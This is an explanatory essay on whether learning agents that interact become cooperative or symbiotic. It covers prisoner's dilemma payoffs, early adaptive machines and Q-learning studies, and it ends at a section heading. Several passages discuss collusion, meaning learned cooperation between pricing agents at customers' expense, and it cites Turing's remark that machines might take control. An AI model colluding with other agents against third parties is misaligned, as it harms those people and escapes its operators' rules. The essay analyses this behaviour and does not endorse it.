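# Whether artificial agents that learn by interacting with each other become cooperative or symbiotic

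## What cooperation and symbiosis mean between learning machines

Multi-agent learning is the study of programs that learn while interacting with one another. Examples include two pricing programs that sell to the same customers, two language models that bargain, and two simulated robots that share a food supply. Each program adjusts its behaviour based on its results, which depend partly on what the other does. People have proposed such arrangements since the 1940s, often hoping that the machines would learn to help each other, perhaps until neither worked well alone. The machines could just as well learn to exploit each other, or to benefit together by harming someone else.

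It is hard to predict which of these will happen, because neither program faces a fixed problem. A program learning to get through a maze can keep using what it has learned because the walls don't move, but when it is dealing with another learner, that learner's behavior can change and earlier lessons may no longer apply.

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions and uses the results to change how it chooses. Its payoff, or reward, is the number its designers built or trained it to maximize; the term does not imply that the agent enjoys anything. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) distinguishes two parts of such an agent, the policy and the learning algorithm. The policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The learning algorithm is the set of rules that revises the policy after experience.

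Rock-paper-scissors shows why it is hard to learn alongside another learner. If agent A always plays rock, agent B's best reply is paper, and B can learn to play it every time. But A is learning too. As A's policy changes, B's best reply changes with it, and paper may start to lose. This problem is called non-stationarity, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) also calls it the "moving target problem". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) formalizes the point that an agent's prospects can improve or worsen while its own policy stays the same.

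According to *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), these changes can't be averaged away as noise, because they come from the structured learning of the other agents and not from a random process that one could easily approximate. The usual proofs that a lone learner will settle on a good policy no longer apply, because they assume that the payoff and the next situation depend only on the current situation and the agent's own action. An independent learner, which treats the other agents as part of its surroundings, may therefore never settle, though an earlier survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), adds that such learners can do well enough in practice. Since the theory doesn't answer the question, one has to look at what particular learners do.

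### A table of payoffs

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents choose at the same moment, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Their payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In a single round, if B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all are worse off if all do so. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, a set of policies that may be bad for every agent but from which none gains by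 changing its own policy alone.

(The table leaves out a good deal. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, point out that cooperating or defecting can be a complex course of behaviour, which an agent must first learn to carry out. The table has a button for each.)

The calculation changes when the same two agents play repeatedly. Suppose each agent values a payoff one round away at a fraction δ of its face value, a payoff two rounds away at δ², and so on. This fraction is called the discount factor. It can also be read as the probability of another round, so at δ = 0.5, a coin toss after each round decides whether the game continues.

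Now let B follow a policy that game theorists call grim trigger. B cooperates until A defects once, and from then on defects for good. If A always cooperates, it collects 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If A defects at once, it collects 5, after which the best it can do against B's permanent defection is 1 per round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is worth at least as much when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when

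δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what A gains in the current round by defecting, and the denominator is the difference between A's score when it defects against a cooperator and its score when both defect. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, because future punishment is discounted too heavily to outweigh two extra points now. Above the threshold, two agents that both follow grim trigger are in equilibrium, and each gets 3 points in every round.

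The argument works only if the game has no known last round. If both agents know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. The threat of losing later cooperation then cannot deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### An equilibrium that learners may never reach

The calculation shows that sufficiently patient learners would have no reason to leave mutual cooperation once they were there, but not that they would get there. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every discount factor, because cooperating with a partner that always defects earns 0 instead of 1 and does not change what the partner does later. At δ = 0.9, the game in the table therefore has an equilibrium worth 30 to each agent and another worth 10, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the learners will reach.

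The question of whether players learn their way to an equilibrium is as old as the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* connects their experiment with this question. The colleagues often cooperated. Economists have since run many such experiments on people. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the data and found that cooperation is more likely when an equilibrium can support it. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* presents laboratory evidence that cooperation may have to be an equilibrium action to grow with experience, but that this is not sufficient.

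Part of the reason is risk. Suppose A must choose between grim trigger and always defecting, and thinks B is equally likely to follow either policy. With the payoffs above, grim trigger does better on average only if δ is at least 0.6. When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but an agent this unsure of its partner does better to defect. Economists call cooperation risk dominant when δ is above 0.6. Even so, the same laboratory study found cases in which cooperation among human players was both an equilibrium action and risk dominant but did not increase with experience.

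One can analyse a simple learning rule more completely than a student in a laboratory. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that remember only the previous round. The agents play the donation game, a relative of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other b. Three policies can be stable when both agents adopt the same one and rarely try random moves. Always defecting is stable whatever the discount factor. Grim trigger requires a discount factor above c/b, the value the threshold formula gives for these payoffs. Win-stay lose-shift, which cooperates after rounds in which both agents made the same choice and defects after the others, requires a discount factor above c/(b − c).

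In their simulations, with b = 5 and c = 1, the agents started out as defectors and typically ended at win-stay lose-shift, so learners can escape mutual defection. They escaped by chance. Each agent revised its estimates from a limited sample of rounds, and fluctuations in those samples occasionally moved the pair out of the region that leads back to defection. The agents were very patient, with a discount factor of 0.999, and grim trigger was of no use at that setting. By the formula of Geng and colleagues, if agents explore at random in one round out of a hundred, grim trigger stops being stable once the discount factor exceeds roughly 0.985, because a sufficiently patient agent gains by trying to restore cooperation after an accidental defection.

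This result does not hold even for the payoffs in the table above. Against a partner that plays win-stay lose-shift, an agent that defects gets 5 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, while an agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 and 3. The totals are equal, but the 5 comes first, so any discounting of future rewards makes defection profitable. A policy that is stable in one social dilemma can fail in a similar one, and learners with no memory of the last round tend to drift toward mutual defection.

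### Cooperation, collusion and the kinds of symbiosis

People use "cooperative" and "symbiotic" loosely of machines, often as compliments. Both words can have a definition that an observer could check.

An agent cooperates when it accepts some loss or risk to act in a way that leaves the agents involved better off than if all of them had acted selfishly. In the table, an agent that cooperates gives up a possible 5 and risks a 0, but if both cooperate, each gets 3 instead of the 1 they would get if both acted selfishly. This definition depends only on actions and payoffs, not on whether the program has anything like goodwill.

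Collusion is cooperation among agents at the expense of a third party or against the rules set for them. If A and B are sellers and "cooperate" means keeping the price high, they still get 3 each instead of 1, a joint gain of 4. But the table leaves out the customers, who might lose 5 between them, some by paying more and some by going without. The payoffs to A and B are the same as in the previous case, so a report that agents "learned to cooperate" is incomplete without an account of who else was affected.

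The biologist Heinrich Anton de Bary defined symbiosis in 1879 as the living together of unlike organisms, and he included harmful relationships. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes how some biologists soon narrowed the word to relationships that benefit both sides, and how most textbooks have since returned to the broad sense. Popular usage has kept the narrow one. Applied to programs, the broad sense means a lasting close association between unlike agents.

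Suppose a program that writes code and a program that tests code each earn 2 points a day working alone. If the writer earns 4 and the tester earns 3 when they work together, the relationship is mutualism. If they earn 4 and 2, it is commensalism, because the writer gains and the tester is unaffected. If they earn 4 and 1, it is parasitism, and the tester is the host. Nils Aall Barricelli found parasitism among programs in 1953, when he ran simulations of numbers that copied themselves along a row of memory cells. Some patterns could copy themselves only in the presence of a host, which might or might not survive.

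Parasitism requires one agent to exploit another over a long period. The 5 and 0 outcome in the payoff table may resemble it, but that outcome is unlikely to last between two competent learners, because the exploited agent can always raise its payoff from 0 to at least 1 by defecting. The exploitation lasts only if that agent learns too slowly, has no better option, or cannot detect what is happening.

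When people ask whether machines might become symbiotic they nearly always mean mutualism, and the evidence for that has to come from separation. Each agent must do worse without the other. Good joint results are not enough, since two programs can score well side by side while one does all the work, or while each would have scored as well alone. The experimenter has to remove A and measure B, then remove B and measure A, with the task and the resources unchanged. Two precautions matter when the agents learn. An agent that has just lost its partner will often do badly for a while simply because its policy suits a situation that no longer exists, so it needs time to adapt before the comparison means much. And if any other program of the same kind would serve equally well as a replacement, what the agent depends on is a service, and the bond with this particular partner is weaker than it looked.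 (The test also has a natural limit in symbiogenesis, the merging of formerly separate replicating entities into one, after which there is no partner left to remove.)

Cooperation and symbiosis can therefore each occur without the other. Two copies of one program that get 3 each in the table cooperate, but they are not symbiotic, because they are alike and either could find another cooperator. A parasite and its host are symbiotic in de Bary's sense but do not cooperate.

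### Four ways of adapting

"Learning" covers several processes that differ in what changes, how fast, and whether the change lasts.

The most familiar form of learning is updating stored numbers from reward. In a small problem, the agent keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation, and in a large one, the numbers are the weights of a neural network. Suppose an agent's estimate for cooperating is 3.0, and it cooperates but gets 0 because its partner defected. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the new result, to 2.7. (The full rule also counts the discounted value of the next situation.) After enough such rounds, the estimate for cooperating falls below the estimate for defecting, and the agent's behaviour switches. The change is gradual and stays in the table or weights until further training overwrites it.

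Selection can change a population of copying programs without any of them learning, because programs that do well leave more copies. For example, a population might start as half cooperators and half defectors, paired at random with the payoffs above, with each kind multiplying in proportion to what it earns. Cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3, so defectors make up two thirds of the next generation and about 82 per cent of the one after. The average payoff falls from 2.25 to about 1.9 and then to about 1.5. Geng and colleagues note that equations of the same form can describe both selection and learning, with the share of a policy in a population taking the place of the probability of an action in a single agent. The comparison is useful but limited, because an exploited copying program just leaves fewer descendants and cannot change its behaviour as a learner can.

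In-context learning is the way a language model adapts within one episode or conversation. The model's weights stay fixed while the history in its context changes, and a model whose partner has defected three times may well defect in the fourth round. This adaptation can be very fast, but it is lost when the conversation ends unless someone, or the model itself, saves notes for the next one. It is hard to distinguish from no learning at all, because a simple fixed rule such as grim trigger can also produce different behaviour depending on the history.

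Unlike the other terms, self-play describes who the partner is. An agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, usually with ordinary weight updates. Some researchers use the term more widely. Maisonhaute and colleagues, for example, distinguish training against agents that only use the same learning algorithm from training against agents that share the same policy. The difference affects which payoffs the agents can get. Two exact copies that see the same situation and choose without randomness must make the same choice, so they can only get 3 each or 1 each, and never the 5 for defecting against a cooperator. An agent that has learned to cooperate under those conditions may have no defence against a stranger that defects. Identical copies also cannot be symbiotic, at least until something in their training or surroundings makes them specialise.

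## Proposals to couple learning machines, from the 1940s to today

William Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist at a mental hospital near Gloucester, built one of the earliest machines whose parts adapted to each other, though in a cruder way than any of these. He called it the homeostat. He first wrote about it in his notebooks in November 1946, according to the British Library (2016). By 1948 he had built it from military surplus parts. Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported that he thought it the closest thing yet to a synthetic human brain.

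### Ashby's homeostat

The homeostat has four identical units, each with a magnet on top that swings like a compass needle. The magnet's position sets the current that its unit sends to the others, and the currents coming in push the magnet. Each unit has a stepping switch with 25 positions, which determines how strongly and in which direction those currents push. Ashby took the settings from a table of random numbers. The four switches together have 390,625 combinations.

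When someone pushes one of the magnets, the machine goes through these steps:

1. The current from that unit changes, which moves the other magnets, and their currents act back on the first.
2. If the present settings oppose the disturbance, all four magnets return to the centre and nothing else happens.
3. If the settings amplify it, the magnets swing further out. Once a magnet is about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch steps to its next position.
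4. The new setting changes the forces on that magnet and, through it, on all the others. The switch keeps stepping at intervals while the magnet stays out of range.
5. The stepping ends when the units happen on a combination that brings every magnet back to the centre.

Ashby called such a system ultrastable. An ordinary autopilot with its connections reversed would keep making an aeroplane's roll worse, while an ultrastable one would change its settings until it corrected the roll.

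A simplified pair of units shows what the switching achieves. Let x and y be the distances of two magnets from the centre. Each magnet drifts back on its own and also gets a push in proportion to the other's position:

dx/dt = −x + ay

dy/dt = −y + bx

A disturbance dies out only if the product ab is less than 1. If a and b are both 2, the product is 4 and the magnets move further and further from the centre. If the first unit's switch then changes a to −2, the product is −4 and both magnets return to the centre. Ashby did much the same with real units when he reversed one connection by hand. This made the pair unstable, and the switch on the other connection compensated at its first step. When he reversed the same connection again, the switch took three steps to compensate.

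This is joint stability, but it isn't cooperation. The condition on ab doesn't depend on whether either unit benefits, and the pair also settles if a is 0, when the second unit has no effect on the first. The units have no payoffs to sacrifice. Even if staying within range counts as a payoff, no unit gains by keeping another out of range, so there is no social dilemma.

The units reach equilibrium whether all of them adapt or one with fixed settings forces the others to adapt to it. Pickering (2010), in *Sketches of Another Future*, points out that Ashby considered both arrangements. Ashby thought of psychiatric treatment in the second way, with the doctor standing firm and the patient changing.

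In one test, Ashby had three units running stably and joined two of their magnets with a glass fibre, so that the magnets had to move together. The units became unstable, went through new settings and settled. When he removed the fibre, they became unstable again. They had found settings that suited the fibre's presence, and with more switching they could presumably have found others that suited its absence. The fibre had done nothing for them, so their instability without it is not evidence of dependence.

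The homeostat learned very little. It kept the first settings that worked but had no record of those that failed, so each new trial was no more likely to succeed than the last. Soler-Adillon and Penny suggest in *Self-organization and novelty* that the machine could have more units and behave in the same manner. A larger machine may eventually settle in the same way, but the search could become hopelessly long. If a random setting has an even chance of suiting any one unit, and must suit all of them at once, four units need 16 trials on average and twenty need about a million. Partial success doesn't help much, because a unit that is still out of range disturbs the ones that had settled.

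### Tortoises, mobiles and a pond

William Grey Walter, a physiologist in Bristol, built machines that reacted to each other more visibly but adapted less. His "tortoises" were wheeled robots that sensed light and touch. As Boden explains in *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises*, a few rules controlled two motors, one for driving and one for steering, according to the light level. In the dark, a tortoise drove at half speed while steering at full speed. In moderate light it stopped steering and drove at full speed, and in strong light it began to steer again. If it touched something, it backed away. Each tortoise also carried a lamp, so two of them would approach each other's lamps, touch, back off and approach again. Neither tortoise learned anything from these encounters, and each would have responded the same way to its own reflection in a mirror.

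Walter built a learning circuit, CORA, which learned by association, like the dogs in Pavlov's experiments. If a whistle repeatedly came just before a flash of light, a robot tortoise with this circuit would learn to approach at the whistle alone. CORA stayed on the workbench, though Walter connected it to the circuitry of a moving tortoise. He designed a later device, IRMA, with the coordination of two or more robots in mind, but it modelled innate responses rather than learned ones. In Boden's account, Walter explored learning and interaction in different machines.

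In *The Natural History of Networks*, the English inventor and theorist Gordon Pask describes an imaginary network whose elements run on a "currency", similar to energy. An element spends currency whenever it sends a signal, and it can gain more only by influencing what the other elements do. A path that has just carried a signal carries the next one more easily, but this effect fades if the path is not used again. Activity also uses up the local currency, which shifts activity elsewhere. So while Ashby's machine came to rest, Pask's network would keep rearranging itself. Its elements also have something to gain from each other, which Ashby's units did not. But currency enters the network at a fixed rate, and the network's rules do not favour an element that helps its neighbours over one that drains them.

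The machines Pask actually built at first adapted to people. Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, describe two from the 1950s. Musicolour turned a musician's playing into a light show and stopped responding to sounds that went on too long, which pushed the musician to try something new. SAKI taught people to use a keyboard for punching data cards. It stored the trainee's response time for each item and made the exercise harder as the trainee got faster. (This is closer to what J. C. R. Licklider in 1960 called "Man-Computer Symbiosis", a different idea that *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) still cites.)

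An early version of SAKI made all the items harder or easier together, according to the trainee's average performance. The task became alternately too hard and too easy, so the trainee's results began to oscillate. Pask had to adjust the difficulty of each item separately. Two systems that adapt to each other can overshoot indefinitely in this way, even when one is designed to help the other.

Pask's *Colloquy of Mobiles*, exhibited in London in 1968, consisted of five machines that hung from the ceiling and interacted with each other. He called two of them male and three female. They had "drives", quantities that built up until something reduced them, and neither the males nor the females could reduce theirs alone. A male, for example, shone a beam of light and needed a female's mirror to reflect it back to a sensor on its own body.

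How much the mobiles learned is less clear. Pickering describes robots that "reciprocally adapted to one another", whereas Soler-Adillon and Penny describe a complex whole made of simple behaviours. A machine whose drives rise and fall will act differently from minute to minute without learning anything. If satisfied drives count as payoffs, the mobiles were mutualists, but they depended on each other because Pask had designed them to, not because they had learned to.

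Pask and the management theorist Stafford Beer also hoped to replace a factory's managers with a pond. The pond, the factory and the market would adjust to each other like units of a homeostat until all three were in equilibrium. The project failed in the early 1960s, which Pickering jokingly attributes to the difficulty of "getting ponds to care about us". Most of these designs had a similar problem, because connecting two adaptive systems doesn't give either one a stake in how the other does.

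### Conversation, checkers and voting

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for a BBC radio programme, Turing said that machines would not die and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits", so people should expect them to take control at some stage. He did not explain here how talking would improve the machines' reasoning, and they could just as well reinforce each other's mistakes.

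In a 1959 paper, Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that learned by playing against itself. It scored positions by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces each side had, and played in two roles, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during the game, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights for the next game, so Alpha faced a stronger opponent. If Alpha lost too often, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's weights, in case small adjustments had led it into a dead end. Samuel reported that a program could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who wrote it.

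Beta stayed the same throughout a game, so Alpha did not have to adapt to an opponent that was also learning. Samuel also had a clear measure of success, because one side won. Both features limit how far his result applies to other learners. Alpha and Beta had strictly opposed interests, so they could not cooperate, and they improved together only because Samuel's procedure copied the better weights from one to the other. Self-play may also produce an agent that is good mainly at beating itself, which is one reason later researchers train agents against varied partners.

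In the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin studied much simpler learners and put many of them into one game. A Tsetlin automaton has two actions and a few memory states for each. A reward moves it deeper into the states for its current action, and a penalty moves it back towards the boundary between the two sets of states. If it gets a penalty at the boundary, it switches to the other action. It has no model of the game or of the other automata.

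In one of these games, each automaton votes yes or no, and a referee then rewards or penalises each one separately, with a probability that depends only on how many voted yes. Suppose there are ten automata and the chance of a reward is highest, at 0.9, when exactly three vote yes. With three memory states for each action, an automaton in its deepest state needs three penalties in a row to switch. The chance of that is 1 in 1,000 when the reward probability is 0.9, and 1 in 8 when it is 0.5. The group therefore tends to stay longer at vote splits with a higher chance of reward, and with enough memory it spends most of its time at the best split.

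The automata learn independently and coordinate without communicating, but the referee has already solved the hard problem of aligning their interests. It gives all ten the same chance of a reward, so at the best split none can gain by changing its vote. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same rule of repeating rewarded actions would lead an automaton away from the best joint result.

### The present-day proposal

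Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) revive the idea on a much larger scale in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that the next leap in machine intelligence will come from many interacting agents, not from a single enormous mind. Their case is partly historical. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy created institutions that held more knowledge than any of their members. They see each of these leaps as the result of a new kind of social organisation, and they expect the next to come from agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results.

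They also cite their own experiment on reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in text before answering. The models' reasoning text contained what looked like debates between different points of view, and when the researchers strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard problems changed. This is decent evidence that argument helps reasoning, but weaker evidence about societies of agents. One model produced all the "debaters", and training rewarded that model for a single correct answer, so no debater could gain by misleading the others.

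The same three writers make a bolder claim in *The Silicon Interior*, an essay from Antikythera, the research group that Bratton directs. The essay is about Moltbook, a social network that had 1.5 million AI agents at the time. It argues that intelligence can increase through more complex interactions as well as through retraining models. It describes agents sharing skills and context files, "much the way bacteria swap genes", and calls this "synthetic symbiogenesis". The term seems too strong, because agents that exchange files remain separate agents.

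Moltbook is also poor evidence that agents did any of this on their own. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to detect human prompting, which disrupts the regular intervals at which the agents' software makes them post. By that measure, the stories that made the site famous, such as agents founding religions, were "overwhelmingly human-driven". Li's finding concerns the viral stories and doesn't rule out that agents gained something from sharing skills. Antikythera itself reports that spam overran the site in little more than a week.

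Evans and colleagues want courts, markets and other institutions for agents, with some AI systems checking others, and they regard conflict as useful. They don't claim that agents will cooperate if left alone. Their proposal therefore depends on how well someone designs the rules, much as the success of Tsetlin's automata depended on the referee.

### Four predictions

Between them, the proposers expected four outcomes from coupling learning machines. None guarantees cooperation, and more than one can occur at once.

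Ashby expected the agents to stop changing their policies after a while and to return to the same pattern after a small disturbance. Learners that settled into permanent mutual defection would confirm this prediction, while endless cycling, as happened with the early SAKI, would count against it.

Turing and, more recently, Evans and colleagues expected agents to improve each other. Each agent should become more capable by interacting with the other, and the improvement should also show with unfamiliar agents or on new tasks, because two agents that have only got used to each other don't count as improved.

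Samuel used escalation, in which each advance by one side makes the other's policy inadequate and forces a new advance. Escalation can produce real skill, but it can also consume effort without changing either side's position relative to the other. The prediction of escalation fails if one side wins for good or both stop finding new replies.

Barricelli tried to reproduce symbiogenesis in a computer, hoping that his self-copying numbers would merge. For agents to merge in this sense, they would have to go from copying themselves separately to copying only as a unit. Close collaboration, shared files or a common goal would not be enough.

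## Two independent learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Ashby predicted that coupled learners eventually stop changing. In the simplest pair that can play the prisoner's dilemma, each agent adjusts only its probability of cooperating and has no memory of earlier rounds. Such a pair does stop changing, but it settles at mutual defection.

### The slide to defection

Let agent 1 cooperate with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. With the payoffs from the first section, agent 1's expected payoff is

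3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

A gradient learner calculates how a small increase in its probability of cooperating would change its payoff, then adjusts that probability in the direction that increases its payoff. The slope of agent 1's payoff in p is −(1 + q), which is negative whatever agent 2 does. Agent 1 therefore always gains by cooperating less, and so does agent 2.

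Suppose both start at 0.5 and change their probabilities by 0.1 times the slope. The slope is −1.5, so both drop to 0.35, and the slide continues:

| Step | Probability of cooperating | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

Neither agent miscalculates. Agent 1 would have earned 2.475 after the first step if agent 2 had stayed at 0.5, but agent 2 moved as well. If the two always moved together, each would earn 1 + 3p − p², which rises all the way from 1 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1. An independent learner can't find that direction, because it computes its slope as if q were fixed. (Learning-aware agents drop this assumption.)

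Smaller learning steps only slow the decline in cooperation, and a more cooperative start makes the gradient toward defection steeper. Giving more weight to future rewards doesn't help either, because a partner with no memory can't reward or punish the agent next round for what it does in this one.

An agent can earn more by cooperating more often if its partner remembers its last move. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) shows this for the donation game, in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. Suppose the partner's chance of cooperating is higher by r after the agent has cooperated than after it has defected. Each extra act of cooperation then costs the agent c and returns br on average, so it raises the agent's payoff when r is greater than c/b. The value of r is 0 for a partner without memory and 1 for tit-for-tat,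 which copies the other agent's last move.

So an entirely selfish learner can still learn to cooperate if its partner's cooperation depends strongly enough on the learner's. The difficulty for two learners is that each has to become such a partner for the other.

### Learners with a memory

Researchers have mostly studied this with Q-learning, a full version of the table-based learning in the first section. Each estimate in the table, Q, is of the total discounted payoff from taking an action now and the best available actions afterwards. An agent that remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma distinguishes four situations, according to who cooperated, and has two actions in each, so its table has eight entries. After every round it revises one of them:

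new Q = old Q + α × (payoff + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor, written as δ in the first section. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it chooses an action at random.

Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation is 20. The agent defects and gets 5, but its partner will now retaliate, and the highest estimate for any action in the new situation is only 12. The experience is worth 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8, so the estimate for defecting falls to 19.58. With repeated updates, this estimate gradually comes to reflect the punishment that follows defection.

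A Q-learner without memory keeps only two estimates, one for each action. Geng and colleagues found that a pair of them can get stuck cooperating most of the time, unlike gradient learners, which slide into defection. In the donation game, this happens when the starting estimates are high enough and the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), or about 0.55 if the benefit b is five times the cost c. Whenever both agents defect for a while, their estimates for defection fall. They rarely update their estimates for cooperation during that time, so those stay high and the agents go back to cooperating. Defection is still the better action throughout, and with more exploration they would learn this. Cooperation between two Q-learners is therefore weak evidence that they have learned to reward and punish each other. A better test would be to make one of them defect and see how the other responds.

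Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried Q-learners against tit-for-tat and against each other. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, which is an ordinary learning problem because tit-for-tat's strategy never changes. With the payoffs used above and a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal play is to always cooperate, which is worth 30, compared with about 26 for alternating between defection and cooperation and 14 for always defecting.

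All the learners had trouble when the other player was also learning. Sandholm and Crites blamed the non-stationarity and the fact that neither agent started with any knowledge of the game, such as a policy that encourages cooperation. The agents did best with longer histories, more prolonged exploration, and lookup tables instead of recurrent neural networks. The advantage of tables is a little surprising, since a recurrent network can in principle retain events from any number of rounds ago. Tables may have done better because they change one entry at a time, while a change to a network's weights can alter its behaviour in many situations.

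An agent that learns to do well against tit-for-tat doesn't learn to play tit-for-tat itself. Geng and colleagues point out that a patient agent's best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate unconditionally, which leaves it with no defence against the next defector it meets. So although tit-for-tat is known as the standard way to sustain cooperation, it is not an equilibrium of the learning process.

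Learners can still end up with a poor result when their interests don't conflict, as Claus and Boutilier (1998) found in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* by giving both agents the same payoff. They compared independent learners with "joint action learners", which observe the partner's actions, estimate the value of each combination and track how often the partner has chosen each action. In a game that gave both agents 10 for matching choices and 0 otherwise, both kinds learned to match quickly, and the joint action learners were only slightly faster. Joint action learners used more information, but before acting they averaged over the partner's likely choices, which left them with nearly the same value estimates as the independent learners.

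In a harder game each agent had three actions. Two combinations paid 10, a safe one paid 2, and if the agents aimed for different 10s they got a large penalty:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| A plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A plays 3 | −100 | 0 | 10 |

While B is still choosing at random, A's first and third actions earn −30 on average and its second earns about 0.7. The same is true for B. Both therefore learn to choose the safe second action, which makes it the other's best reply, and they almost certainly end up with 2 each. Claus and Boutilier proved that, if exploration decreases in a suitable way, both kinds of learner will reach an equilibrium in games of common interest, but not necessarily the best one.

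The proposed remedy was to make joint action learners optimistic, so that they rated each action partly by the best result it would bring if the partner made the matching choice. Learners that ignored how likely a match was could not coordinate on one of the two payoffs of 10, but those that took this likelihood into account reached one of the best equilibria in every trial. The experiments were preliminary, but they suggest that learners need a reason to keep trying an action that has gone badly so far.

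### A proof that Q-learners can cooperate

In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) study two copies of a Q-learner that share one table of Q-values, remember only the previous round and start by always defecting. They prove that under certain conditions the copies learn win-stay lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates after a round in which both players made the same choice.

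A numerical example illustrates the proof, using the payoffs from the paper's experiments: 3.8 for defecting against a cooperator, 3.6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, and 1.8 for cooperating with a defector. With the paper's discount factor of 0.6, permanent defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 and permanent cooperation is worth 9. Suppose the agents' starting estimates after mutual defection are 6.5 for defecting and 6 for cooperating, and after mutual cooperation, 8 for defecting and 7 for cooperating. The learning rate is 0.1 and the agents do not explore.

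1. Both agents defect and get 2 per round, less than they expected. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 6.5 towards 5. After ten rounds it is just below 6, the estimate for cooperating.
2. Both now cooperate after mutual defection. After mutual cooperation they still defect, because 8 is more than 7, so they alternate between the two. The estimate of 8 falls towards 6.5, which is what this alternation is really worth, and after another 14 rounds it drops below 7.
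3. Both now cooperate after mutual cooperation too, and the estimate for doing so rises towards 9. Nothing leads them to change again.

The agents learn win-stay lose-shift only if the starting values fall within certain ranges. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection had started below 5, the agents would never have tried it. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation had started below 6.5, they would have kept alternating. The programmer chooses these values, and Bertrand and colleagues found in simulation that the agents did not learn the strategy when the values broke any one of the conditions.

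A more serious limitation is that the payoff of 3.8 for exploiting a cooperator never comes up in these steps, because identical copies that don't explore always make the same move. The run would be the same if that payoff were 100. Without exploration, the agents learn that mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than mutual defection, but they never encounter the incentive to exploit a cooperator, which is what makes the game a dilemma.

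With exploration they experience it, and the proof needs a further condition. The discount factor must exceed the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In their game this threshold is 0.2/1.6, or 0.125. The payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 fail the condition at any discount factor, for the reason given in the first section, so the proof doesn't cover the most familiar version of the prisoner's dilemma. When the condition holds, a small enough learning rate and ε bring the probability that the agents reach a cooperative policy arbitrarily close to 1. But "cooperative" here includes the alternating policy of step 2, so this guarantee is weaker than the one for agents that don't explore.

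In simulations, smaller learning rates and less exploration led to cooperation more often, and at ε = 0.2 none of the runs achieved it. Neural networks also learned win-stay lose-shift, after about 6,000 iterations, in a small experiment with five runs. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that the proof depends on self-play. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners kept switching between policies but played win-stay lose-shift most of the time. (They call any policy other than always defecting "collusive", because their interest is in pricing programs. In this game there are no customers to lose out.)

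### Choosing partners

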